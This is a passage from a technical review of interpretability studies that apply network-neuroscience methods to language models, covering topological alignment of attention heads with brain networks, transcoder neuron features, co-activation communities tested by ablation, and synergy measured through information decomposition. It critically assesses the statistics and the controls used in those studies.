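Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*, made a much broader comparison, covering 62,480 attention heads from 151 language, vision and multimodal models. Each head yields one graph, in which the nodes are positions in the input (50 for text and 197 for images) and the links show how strongly one position attends to another. To avoid depending on any particular input, they calculated attention from position alone:

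A = softmax((P W_Q (P W_K)ᵀ + R) / √d)

P holds the model's position vectors, R is a bias for relative position in models that have one, and d is the dimension of the head's query vectors. The graph therefore describes where a head would attend if the tokens had no content. The two directions of each link were then averaged, so attention from one position to another counts the same as attention in the reverse direction.

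For the brain, they averaged resting-state correlations among 136 regions over 1,042 young adults and divided the resulting graph into seven standard networks, such as the visual and default mode networks. They described the graph of each attention head and each brain network by five numbers: average clustering, modularity, the standard deviation of the nodes' degrees, average shortest path length and global efficiency. The cosine similarities between a head's five numbers and those of each brain network are the head's seven coordinates in a "topological alignment space".

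The heads formed an arc in this space, and Chen and colleagues divided them into four groups of increasing similarity to the brain. In the language categories, 52.8% to 89.2% of heads fell into the most similar group. Vision models varied more. Those trained to capture the overall meaning of an image mostly resembled brain networks for attention and abstract thought, while a model trained to fill in missing pixels fell into the least similar group. Fine-tuning made little difference.

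Two graphs can be highly similar in this space even if their numbers differ, because the cosine compares only the direction of the two lists. Chen and colleagues standardize the five measures first. If a head is slightly above average and a brain network is far above average, each by a uniform amount across all five measures, their similarity is 1. Three of the measures (clustering, path length and efficiency) also correlate strongly with one another, so two graphs can effectively differ in fewer than five dimensions. In two dimensions, two random directions have a cosine above 0.8 about 20% of the time.

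Chen and colleagues built null models by rewiring each brain network 1,000 times in each of three ways, and found that the attention heads resembled the real networks more than the rewired ones. But they randomized only the brain networks, not the model. Correlation networks are more clustered than their rewired copies, so any graph with high clustering could pass this test, whether or not it came from a trained model.

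Most current language models have no position vectors. They use rotary position embedding, which marks position by rotating each query and key. For these models, Chen and colleagues took GPT-2's position vectors, rescaled them and passed them through the other model's weights. They checked this substitution on two Qwen models by trying other vectors, including a shuffled set, and the similarity profiles hardly changed. If shuffling means reordering the positions, the test with the shuffled set can't fail, because renumbering the nodes leaves all five measures unchanged.

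Random vectors were a more serious check, and Chen and colleagues take the stable results to mean that the learned weights produce the pattern. The results could also mean that almost any input and any weights would produce it. Attention maps averaged over real inputs also gave consistent profiles, which supports using random vectors in place of real inputs but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Testing a model with random weights would, as it did for part of the match between head communities and a known circuit in GPT-2. Chen and colleagues report no untrained model in their main text.

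Across 30 vision models, similarity to the brain did not correlate significantly with image recognition accuracy (r = 0.266, p = 0.156). Chen and colleagues consider this inconclusive because the sample is small. The similarity score also depends on how many heads a model has, because it is a sum over heads and not an average. If every head contributed −0.5, a model with 144 heads would score −72 and one with 384 heads would score −192.

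They caution that two networks "can exhibit identical values for these metrics while performing completely different computations", and note that social and transportation networks share similar properties. They present the space as a way to find hypotheses and compare training methods. One surprising result of using it this way is that DINOv2 resembles the brain less than either its predecessor or its successor.

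### How much a match is worth

Matching numbers support a shared organization only to the extent that they would be unlikely without one. *EEG-Based Functional Brain Networks* describes small-world and scale-free structure as "ubiquitous properties in many natural networks", which is a reason to discount both. Suppose, for illustration, that each of Deng and Jin's four signatures would appear in 80% of networks built this way even without a cortex-like organization. If the signatures were independent, all four would appear in 41% of those networks, and finding them would raise the odds of a cortex-like organization by a factor of at most 2.4. The true factor would be smaller because the signatures aren't independent: hubs shorten paths, and communities raise clustering.

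*A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues for borrowing the methods of network neuroscience without the loose analogy to the brain. It recommends that researchers state their nodes, links, input texts and null model, and a behavior the graph should predict. Without these details, it warns, claims about small worlds or modularity "mainly report preprocessing choices". Under its proposed criteria, a claim about small-world structure would fail if the small-world index were no higher than in random networks with the same layers and density, and if the hubs predicted nothing beyond what single units predict. Both conditions are demanding, but the second is more useful here because it concerns the model itself rather than its resemblance to the cortex.

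### Features that are neurons

Comparisons based on sparse features also assume that the features are real parts of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many of them are single MLP neurons under another name. In Gemma 3, the activity of neuron i is the product of two readings of the input x:

aᵢ = σ(gᵢ) uᵢ, where gᵢ = w_gate · x and uᵢ = w_up · x

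When the neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to one direction: w_up + w_gate if its activity is positive and w_up − w_gate if its activity is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 (0.7 in stricter counts).

The table shows how common neuron features are in Gemma Scope 2 transcoders with about 262,000 features per layer. The first two columns of figures describe one layer, two-thirds of the way through each model, using the looser cutoff. The last two columns give averages over each half of the model, using the stricter cutoff.

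| Model | Share of features | Share of all firings | Firings, first half of layers | Firings, second half of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

Neuron features are a minority of each transcoder's features, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as the others. If Deng and Jin's links depend on how often features fire together, many of the hubs in the later layers are probably ordinary neurons. That would arguably make the hubs more real, because the architecture defines neurons, whereas a transcoder's features depend on its training.

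Shabalin and Piotrowski showed that a transcoder's features depend on its random starting weights. They trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in those weights. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, only 9,800 features in one had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of those matched neurons. A community made of features without a close match might not reappear after retraining. The result varies with the type of transcoder. With transcoders of the type used in Gemma Scope 2, which had about 262,000 features, some 67,000 features recurred, although only 13,000 features matched neurons.

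The other features also capture little of how the layer responds to small changes in its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared that response in the real block and in the transcoder, and found a similarity of about 0.3 out of 1. Neuron features alone gave the same figure, and all the others together gave about 0.05. Transcoders do pick up some specific concepts that single neurons miss. For 75.6% of a set of two-word phrases, such as "social security", the best transcoder feature in Gemma 3 4B responded most strongly to a passage containing the phrase. The figure for neurons was 0%. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents such concepts.

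Their figures don't cover Gemma 3 270M, and Deng and Jin's transcoders are much narrower than those in the table. For the 1B model, each layer has 16,384 features for 6,912 neurons, or about 2.4 features per neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below four, which seems to mean fewer than four features per neuron. They also tested a Gemma 3 1B transcoder with about 16,000 features on 113 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or toxic language. On average, the best single neuron ranked a positive example above a negative one 85.5% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the best single feature.

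Deng and Jin could repeat their analysis on the model's neurons, keeping only the few dozen most active at each token to match a transcoder's sparsity. If the same communities and hubs appeared, they would be properties of the model. If they appeared only among the transcoder's features, training a second transcoder from different starting weights would show whether they are specific to the first one.

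## Co-activation communities tested by ablation

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) built a network from the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, rather than from a transcoder's features, and tested its communities by switching off neurons while the model processed new texts. They made no comparison with the brain. They looked for groups of neurons first and worked out their functions afterwards, whereas Han and colleagues had started from tasks and looked for the neurons behind them.

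There was already some evidence that MLP neurons were a good choice of unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that lets the same model match verbs to their subjects. About 200 MLP neurons were enough, while it took about 100 times as many MLP output coordinates, the units in which Liu and colleagues found their functional networks.

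### Linking neurons by influence

Shilov and colleagues collected ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and math texts. For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token:

a = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

Here h is the neuron's activity, ŷ is the model's most probable next token, and the second factor is how steeply the log of that token's probability changes with h. As in the attribution patching that Han and colleagues used, the product estimates the effect of an intervention, here switching the neuron off. With a score of 0.6, switching the neuron off could lower a probability of 0.8 to about 0.44. Even a very active neuron scores zero if the prediction doesn't depend on it.

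The score was checked against neurons that Sheridan Feucht and colleagues had linked to arithmetic by another method. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the relevant layer included 61 to 93% of those neurons, depending on the type of question.

They then kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which gives 150 neurons per prompt, and counted how often each pair appeared together. As with sparse features, raw counts favor popular units. Shilov and colleagues therefore used a z-score, which measures how far a count exceeds what the two neurons' individual frequencies would produce. They describe it only in words, but a standard version is

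z = (n_AB − E) / √E, where E = n_A n_B / N

N is the number of prompts, n_A and n_B are the numbers of prompts on which neuron A and neuron B made the top five, and n_AB is the number on which both did. The table applies this formula to two invented pairs, with N set to ten million.

| | Two popular neurons | Two rare neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which each neuron makes the top five | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
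| Shared prompts expected by chance (E) | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Actual shared prompts | 101,000 | 20 |
| z | 3.2 | 63 |

Shilov and colleagues required a z-score of at least 8 and at least five shared prompts for a link, so only the rare pair would be linked. Without the five-prompt minimum, the rare pair would be linked even if it shared only three prompts, because its z-score would be 9.2.

This formula still favors popular neurons. Because there are so many prompts, the popular pair would qualify by sharing 103,000 of them, just 3% more than expected. For two neurons that seldom make the top five, z is also roughly √N times the correlation between their records of making it. The network is therefore still a kind of functional network, based on influence instead of activity, and has the same common-input confound.

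### Communities at several resolutions

Modularity is a poor guide to small communities in a network of this size. Imagine a ring of groups, each with five fully linked nodes and a single link to the next group. Modularity favors merging neighboring groups once the ring has more than 22 of them, although the groups themselves haven't changed. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed an alternative that avoids this problem, the constant Potts model. In a common form, it scores a division as

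H = Σ [ w_c − γ n_c(n_c − 1)/2 ]

where w_c is the total weight of the links inside community c and n_c is its number of nodes. Two groups should merge only if the average link between them, counting missing links as zero, is stronger than γ.

Shilov and colleagues ran the Leiden algorithm at six values of the resolution parameter γ from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked in the top five on more than 20% of prompts. Higher values of γ produce smaller communities. For example, suppose two groups of three neurons have links of weight 300 inside each group and an average of 100 between them. All six neurons form one community at γ = 64, they form two at γ = 128, and each neuron is alone at γ = 512.

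### Testing necessity and sufficiency

The tests used another ten million prompts. Shilov and colleagues set neurons to zero at the last token and measured the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the intact model's probability for each possible next token and q is the probability after the change. D is zero if nothing changes. If the model was certain of the next token, a value of 0.2 means that the token's probability has fallen to 0.82, and a value of 0.7 means that it has fallen to 0.50.

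A community is necessary in a set of layers if switching off its neurons there gives a KL divergence of at least 0.7. It is sufficient if the divergence stays at or below 0.2 when only its neurons and the always-on neurons remain active in those layers. Any community could pass the sufficiency test in layers that hardly affect the output, so Shilov and colleagues also required a divergence of at least 0.7 when only the always-on neurons remained active. A community must pass all three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers, but these don't have to be all the layers it spans.

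The best-studied community has six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. After "an", these neurons favor words that begin with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues tested the community on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which they chose without regard to whether the community passed on them.

| What stays active in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Everything except the community | 4.99 |
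| Only the four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| The community and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Switching off six random neurons had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because most neurons hardly matter to any given prediction. The sufficiency result is still striking, since ten neurons can replace about 86,000 with little change in the prediction.

The necessity result is less clear, because removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers. Some of the damage may come from upsetting the balance among the remaining neurons. Arora and colleagues replaced neurons' activity with its average instead of zero, and repeating the necessity test that way would show how much of the effect depends on the replacement value.

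Other communities have similarly specific effects. The table gives the model's top prediction and its probability with and without each community.

| Function | Neurons | End of the prompt | Intact | Without the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel after "an" | 6 | "Diagnostic services play an" | essential (0.75) | crucial (0.33) |
| "Is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "into five envelopes so that there" | are (1.00) | is (0.65) |
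| Copying a name from the text | 7 | "should check the" (after a mention of Delta.exe) | Delta (1.00) | location (0.85) |
| Multiplication | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (1.00) | 43 (0.51) |
| Holding down the word "fraction" | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (0.21) | fractions (0.74) |

These changes are much more informative than the general collapse that followed Zheng and colleagues' hub ablation. For example, when the multiplication community is ablated, the model still completes the factorization with a two-digit prime, but the wrong one.

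The neurons in a community can also replace one another. Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 subsets of the six-neuron "an" community on 100 prompts where it had passed the tests. With only these neurons and the always-on ones active in the six layers, removing any one community neuron left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the strongest neuron along with one other raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. A search that switched off neurons one at a time would have missed this group. In the copying community, however, removing one particular neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

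### Coverage and alternative selections

At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. The figure drops to 8.7% if a single community has to pass in at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for at least twelve layers. Communities of 16 neurons or fewer passed in at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

Most of the functions are simple. Shilov and colleagues found 5,281 communities at γ = 256 that passed on at least ten prompts, and a language model sorted them by function. It labeled 42.3% as completing common phrases and 19.5% as adjusting the probability of a particular word. Retrieval and computation made up 3.7%. Grammar communities made up 2.9% but accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the sorted communities covered.

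In a smaller experiment that used one million prompts to find communities, Shilov and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the top five neurons. The table shows how many test prompts the best 10,000 communities covered.

| Selection | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activity times slope | 9.94% |
| Slope alone | 6.31% |
| Activity alone (three versions) | 2.53–2.74% |
| Activity times slope, with neurons shuffled between communities | 2.91% |

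Shuffling is a much better control than picking random neurons. It keeps each community's size and layers and reuses the same influential neurons, so it tests whether the grouping matters. The grouping clearly matters, but shuffled communities still reach nearly 30% of the full coverage. There are thousands of communities to try on each prompt, and a single strong neuron may be enough to pass in one layer. Shuffled results for the four-layer and twelve-layer criteria would help show how often whole groups are responsible.

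The most important result for studies based on correlated activity is that groups based on activity alone did slightly worse than shuffled groups of influential neurons. Shilov and colleagues linked neurons that were often among the five most active in their layer, rather than computing a Pearson correlation over all tokens, so a correlation graph might still do better. But the result shows that frequent joint activity can be a poor guide to which neurons produce a prediction together.

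*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided all the neurons in three Qwen2.5 models into 5 to 20 modules by activity, while also sorting the input texts by topic. With five modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, its algorithm scored 56.9, compared with 34.6 for the best standard clustering method. But the algorithm is designed to maximize this score, which combines high activity within modules with balanced module sizes, so a high score doesn't establish that the neurons in a module need one another.

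### Components for concepts and relations

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, again linked features by their activity, but made more detailed predictions about what the resulting groups would do. They studied Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, which describe the residual stream at each layer using 16,384 features. In each prompt, the model had to give a relation of a concept, such as the capital of China, after three examples about other countries.

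Deng and colleagues took the five most active features at every token in every layer, and linked features in neighboring layers if their activity over the prompt correlated above 0.9. They then removed features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, which is a cruder way to correct for how common a feature is than a z-score. Each connected group of features that remained is called a component. When they switched components off, usually only two or three per prompt had a large effect on the answer.

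The case for the components depends on the interventions, because the correlations provide little information. A prompt has only a few dozen tokens, and two features that are both active only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, regardless of what they do. The residual stream also carries information forward from layer to layer, so a component may be one piece of information that the autoencoders detect repeatedly rather than a group of interacting features.

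With the China component turned off, the model's top answer for the capital of China changed from Beijing (97%) to Madrid (39%), followed by Warsaw and Rome. With the capital component turned off, no answer had a probability above 12%, and "China" was among the top three. Without the China component, the model still answered with capitals, but of other countries, as one would expect if the components represent the concept and the relation separately.

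Deng and colleagues then switched off one component and amplified another, using differently worded questions. They counted it as a success when the model gave the answer for the amplified concept or relation. The last column shows the results when they replaced both the concept and the relation at once.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency or language of 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
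| Translation of 11 words into three languages | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Five transformations of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

In a prompt about China's currency, amplifying the components for Nigeria and capital led the model to answer "Abuja" with a probability of 70%. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, replacing both components in prompts about country facts worked 92% of the time.

The method failed for some relations. Amplifying the component for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never produced the intended answer. Switching off verb components also lowered accuracy on unrelated country questions to 73%, whereas switching off translation components left it at 100%.

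The components did better than single features. For country facts, using only the most influential feature for each concept and relation gave success rates of 83%, 83% and 75%. Part of the advantage could come from intervening in many layers instead of one. A fairer comparison would use the same number of layers for both interventions.

The success rates are probably somewhat too high. Deng and colleagues chose the components by hand, partly by checking which ones changed the answers in the expected way, and tuned the amplification strength on the same questions they used to measure success. The tuning matters a lot for country concepts, where success fell from 96% at a strength of 0.10 to 54% at 0.20 and 17% at 0.30. Choosing components and strengths on some countries and testing them on others would give a better estimate.

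Results with transcoders were much weaker. Deng and colleagues lowered the correlation threshold to 0.7 and found usable components for only seven of the 11 words. Changing the target language worked about 27% of the time, compared with 98% for the sparse autoencoders. For some prompts, they could switch off almost all of the most active features without changing the answer. They think some of the relevant information was in the transcoder's error (what it fails to reconstruct). The components may also be easier to find in the residual stream, which holds the information, than in the MLP blocks that process it.

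### Combining without visible links

The model must combine Nigeria with the idea of a capital to pick out Abuja, because neither is enough alone. The co-activation graph doesn't show how the model does this. By definition, two components of the graph have no path between them, even when the model uses both to produce one answer. The absence of links between two groups is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps their information apart.

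The "an" community has a similar limitation. When it replaces nearly all the MLP neurons in its six layers, the model usually still predicts the right word, not just any word that starts with a vowel. The attention heads and the other 26 layers, which Shilov and colleagues left intact, must help carry the sentence's meaning to the prediction. The community supplies one constraint, and the tests don't show where the model combines it with the others. Scoring neurons only at the last token also misses work done at earlier tokens.

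Both methods may even exclude the units that do the most combining. Shilov and colleagues set aside the always-on neurons and assigned each remaining neuron to only one community at a given resolution, although a neuron could contribute to several functions. Deng and colleagues excluded the most common features, and in preliminary experiments, switching those features off made the model's output incoherent. Common units might only keep the model's activity in a normal range, but some could connect specialized groups. To help distinguish these roles, researchers could add the common units back and test whether they are necessary for combining a concept with a relation, but not for recognizing either one.

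## Synergy between attention heads

A model that names Nigeria's capital has to combine a concept (Nigeria) with a relation (capital of), and some kinds of combination don't show up in pairwise correlations. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips with values 0 or 1, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The correlation between any two of the three variables is zero. Each flip alone provides 0 bits of information about Y, but both together provide 1 bit, which determines Y completely.

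Synergy is information available only from several sources together, while redundancy is information that each source provides on its own. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured both between attention heads and concluded that language models develop a "synergistic core" much like the human brain's.

### Dividing up information

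Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

The information from X₁ alone, I(X₁; Y), is the redundancy plus unique₁, and likewise for X₂. This gives three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to add a rule for one of the parts. A common choice is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets redundancy equal to the information from the weaker source. It follows that

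synergy = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − max[ I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) ]

The table applies this rule to four simple targets. X₁ and X₂ are the same coin flip in the second row and independent in the others. The unique parts are zero in every row.

| Target Y | Bits from each source | Bits from both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of the two | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The shared flip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
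| 1 only if both are 1 ("and") | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| The pair (X₁, X₂) itself | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is odd, because two independent flips have nothing in common and don't interact.

Integrated information decomposition extends the idea to two units over time. The sources are the units' current values, and the target is their next values. Information can be redundant, unique to the first unit, unique to the second, or synergistic. It can take any of these four forms now and any of them at the next step, which makes 16 parts. For example, information that is unique to one unit now and redundant at the next step has been copied to the other unit. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use only the part that is redundant at both steps and the part that is synergistic at both.

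Suppose two units take random values of 0 or 1, but alternate between matching and differing from one step to the next. Neither unit's value alone predicts anything about the next step, but the two values together predict whether the units will match next. This is 1 bit of information, all of it persistent synergy. Shuffling the steps would destroy the synergy, but the Pearson correlation between the units would be zero before and after.

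To score each head, the researchers average its synergy and its redundancy over all the pairs it belongs to. They rank the heads from lowest to highest on each average, then subtract the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In a model with 144 heads, a head that ranks 120th for synergy and 40th for redundancy scores 80. Because the scores add up to zero, some heads will lean toward synergy and others toward redundancy in any model, even one with random weights, so only the location of these heads is informative.

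### The human synergistic core

The method comes from *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to resting fMRI scans of 100 people, with the brain divided into 232 regions. Redundancy was relatively high in regions for sensation and movement, while synergy was relatively high in the default mode and executive control networks, which neuroscientists associate with complex thought.

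Ordinary functional connectivity, measured by correlation, also revealed little about synergy in their results. Across pairs of regions, it had an average correlation of 0.62 with redundancy and −0.29 with synergy. Luppi and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting functional connectivity as integration if integration means combining information rather than just sharing it.

They also linked synergy to human evolution. Synergy made up 93.7% of the total information in human brains and 90.1% in macaque brains, while redundancy made up about 1% in both. The regions that lean most toward synergy also tend to be larger in humans than in chimpanzees, relative to the rest of the cortex (a correlation of 0.40).

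Finally, they treated the synergy and redundancy values as two networks. The synergy network had higher global efficiency (2.47 versus 0.07) and lower modularity (0.003 versus 0.29) than the redundancy network. They take this as evidence that synergy supports integration across the brain and redundancy supports specialized processing.

However, the synergy network scores as efficient because its link values are larger, so the efficiency result is little evidence of how the network is arranged. In a weighted network, the length of a link is usually 1 divided by its strength. Synergy links had an average strength of 2.41 within the standard brain networks and 2.47 between them. With links this uniform, the shortest route between two regions is nearly always the direct one, so global efficiency is the average link strength. This uniformity is also why the network has almost no modularity.

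### The same pattern in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues studied attention heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They also studied DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, in which MLP blocks contain many smaller networks (experts) and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In that model, the units they analyzed were experts.

The researchers used 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories ranging from grammar correction to creative writing and social understanding. The tasks included working out how many of 15 apples are left after giving away 5 and coming up with a sport that people could play on Mars. Each model generated a 100-token answer, and the researchers recorded the length of every head's output vector at each token, much as Li and colleagues did for their correlation network.

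In every model, the middle layers tended toward synergy, while the early and late layers tended toward redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare the early and late layers to the brain's sensory and motor regions because these layers are closest to the model's input and output.

To test whether the pattern comes from the architecture, the researchers repeated the analysis on checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The scores looked random across layers at the start of training, and the pattern emerged gradually. This is good evidence that training produces the pattern, at least in one model. The analysis doesn't show how strong the pattern is, because the researchers rescaled each curve to a standard range, which makes small differences between layers look as large as big ones.

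The synergy networks also had higher global efficiency than the redundancy networks in every model, and the redundancy networks had higher modularity. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues consider this a close match with the brain. But they don't describe adjusting for average link strength, so the synergy networks may again score higher on efficiency only because the synergy values are larger.

### Damaging and training the core

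The researchers then switched off heads one by one, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model. They gave both versions the text the intact model had written, so early differences could not build up. In all four models tested, removing heads (or experts) in this order changed the predictions more than removing them in random order, which they tried five times.

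In a second test, they added random noise to the weights of a group of heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Noise lowered accuracy most when added to the most synergistic 25% of heads, less in random heads, and least in redundant heads. They show the sizes of these effects only in charts.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether training the synergistic heads improves a model more than training other heads. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They updated only the most synergistic half of the heads, only the most redundant half, or a random half. They ran each version five times for 5,000 steps and kept the best of six checkpoints from the second half of each run.

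| Comparison | Advantage of training the synergistic half (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| Against a random half | about 1.4 |
| Against the redundant half | about 5.0 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation between runs, with a correction for small samples. A g of 5.0 is very large, but the gain in accuracy may still be small. If runs typically differed by 0.2 percentage points, for example, it would be a gain of one point. The g of 1.4 is very uncertain because each group had only five runs, and its 95% confidence interval is from about 0 to nearly 3.

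When the researchers trained the model on worked solutions instead (supervised fine-tuning), the three versions did not differ significantly. They explain this by citing earlier findings that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorization while reinforcement learning encourages generalization. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they measured the versions on the same benchmark. Testing the trained models on a different kind of problem would show whether the synergistic half generalizes better.

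### A formal criterion for emergence

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, use the study as one of three main examples in a broader argument. They point out that AI researchers apply "synergy" and "emergence" to many different things, including interactions between attention heads, teams of AI agents that outperform any single agent, and people who do better with an AI assistant than alone. Without a shared definition, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behavior emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes.

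They describe several tests. The most practical starts with a quantity V that describes the whole system, such as a team's total error, and calculates

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where the Xₖ are the parts. If Ψ is positive, V predicts its own future better than the parts do separately. In the example of two units that alternately match and differ, let V be whether they match. Then Ψ is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If both units instead switch together between 0 and 1 at every step, and V is their shared value, Ψ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Riedl and Rosas consider a negative result inconclusive, because the formula subtracts redundant information more than once and can hide synergy that is really there.

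Riedl and Rosas extend their argument to mixture-of-experts models. Identical experts could provide only redundant information, so synergy requires experts that differ, and they suggest that sending each token to more experts increases it. They cite the synergistic core study in support, but that study included only one mixture-of-experts model and did not vary the number of experts per token. They also take the agreement between heads and experts as a sign that the core is a general property of trained transformers, but one model is weak evidence for this. It's unclear what value an expert gets for tokens that the router doesn't send to it. If the value is zero, an expert's score depends partly on how often the router selects it.

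Riedl and Rosas answer the objection that simpler measures would do by saying that they don't want to replace those measures. They see the decomposition mainly as a way to identify what a simpler measure captures. This is reasonable, because "integration" can mean that two units carry the same information or that they combine different information. Several of the studies of correlation networks would have benefited from this distinction.

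However, the core study doesn't establish emergence by the stricter version of Riedl and Rosas's criterion, which requires predicting an outcome relevant to the task. The study measures how well the lengths of two heads' outputs predict their own next values. Riedl and Rosas also accept a system's own future as a target, but that kind of synergy could be irrelevant to whether the model gets an answer right.

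### Synergy between units that don't interact

The MMI rule can also find synergy where there is no interaction, as in the last row of the first table. The same problem arises with units that change over time. Suppose two heads are completely unrelated, and each one's current output length provides 0.1 bits about its own next length. One would expect the total of 0.2 bits to be entirely unique information. Under the MMI rule, persistent synergy is instead twice the smaller of the two amounts, or 0.2 bits, and persistent redundancy is zero. Some of the other 15 parts are negative and cancel the positive ones.

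A head would therefore look synergistic if its output length changed smoothly from token to token and was only weakly related to that of other heads. The middle layers might fit this description after training, for instance if their heads responded to the topic of a passage while those in the outer layers responded to individual words. The same effect may explain why synergy makes up over 90% of the information in both human and macaque brains, since many pairs of brain regions are only weakly related.

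Luppi and colleagues tested for this in the brain by scrambling each region's signal in a way that preserved its relation to its own past but removed its relation to other regions. When they recalculated the ranks, the correlation with the expansion of the human cortex fell from 0.40 to 0.09, so self-prediction alone can't account for the original correlation. They also found more synergy in humans than in macaques when they included only people whose overall functional connectivity was within the macaque range.

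Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such test for language models. A simple version would shift each head's record by a different number of tokens and repeat the analysis. If the middle layers still tended toward synergy, the pattern would not be due to interactions between heads. Riedl and Rosas recommend a similar comparison with shuffled data, and more than one time step, for any study of this kind.

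They also advise checking results with a second redundancy measure that can give a different result from the first. The choice of measure can matter greatly. For the "and" target, MMI gives a synergy of 0.50 bits, while a measure that Riedl and Rosas describe, based on what one could reveal about the inputs jointly without revealing either one, gives 0.31. They acknowledge that no measure is best for every purpose, though many agree in practice. For signals that follow a bell curve, most measures reduce to MMI. Luppi and colleagues chose MMI for this reason, and they obtained similar brain maps after converting the signals to zeros and ones.

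It is unclear which measure the core study used. Its methods section gives Williams and Beer's original measure, I_min, but Riedl and Rosas say it used MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers. Using I_min instead of MMI would not solve the problem of independent sources, because I_min also yields 1 bit of synergy in the last row of the table.

### Pairs of heads and single numbers

Analyzing only pairs of heads would miss much of what heads do together, even with a perfect measure. For example, suppose three coin flips are each recorded as 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if their sum is odd and 0 otherwise. Any two flips provide no information about Y, but all three determine it, so an analysis of pairs would find no synergy. Including larger groups quickly becomes impractical, because a model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Riedl and Rosas note that a full decomposition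 is already intractable for six variables, and they describe the core study's results as evidence about synergy between pairs only.

The study also reduces each head's output vector to its length. If a head represents "singular" with one vector and "plural" with the opposite vector, both have the same length, so the analysis misses any synergy that depends on the distinction. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this and the absence of MLP neurons as limitations. Because of these limitations, the early and late layers may combine more information than their scores suggest.

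### The middle of the model

The ablation and training experiments show that the score identifies useful heads, whether or not it really measures synergy. But the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers and the redundant heads mostly in the early and late layers, so choosing heads by how close they are to the middle might work just as well.

There are independent reasons to expect the middle layers to matter. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite studies showing that these layers have richer representations than the outer ones and are responsible for generalizing to unfamiliar data. Removing the most synergistic heads first also concentrates the damage in a few neighboring layers, whereas random removal spreads it across all layers, leaving each partly working.

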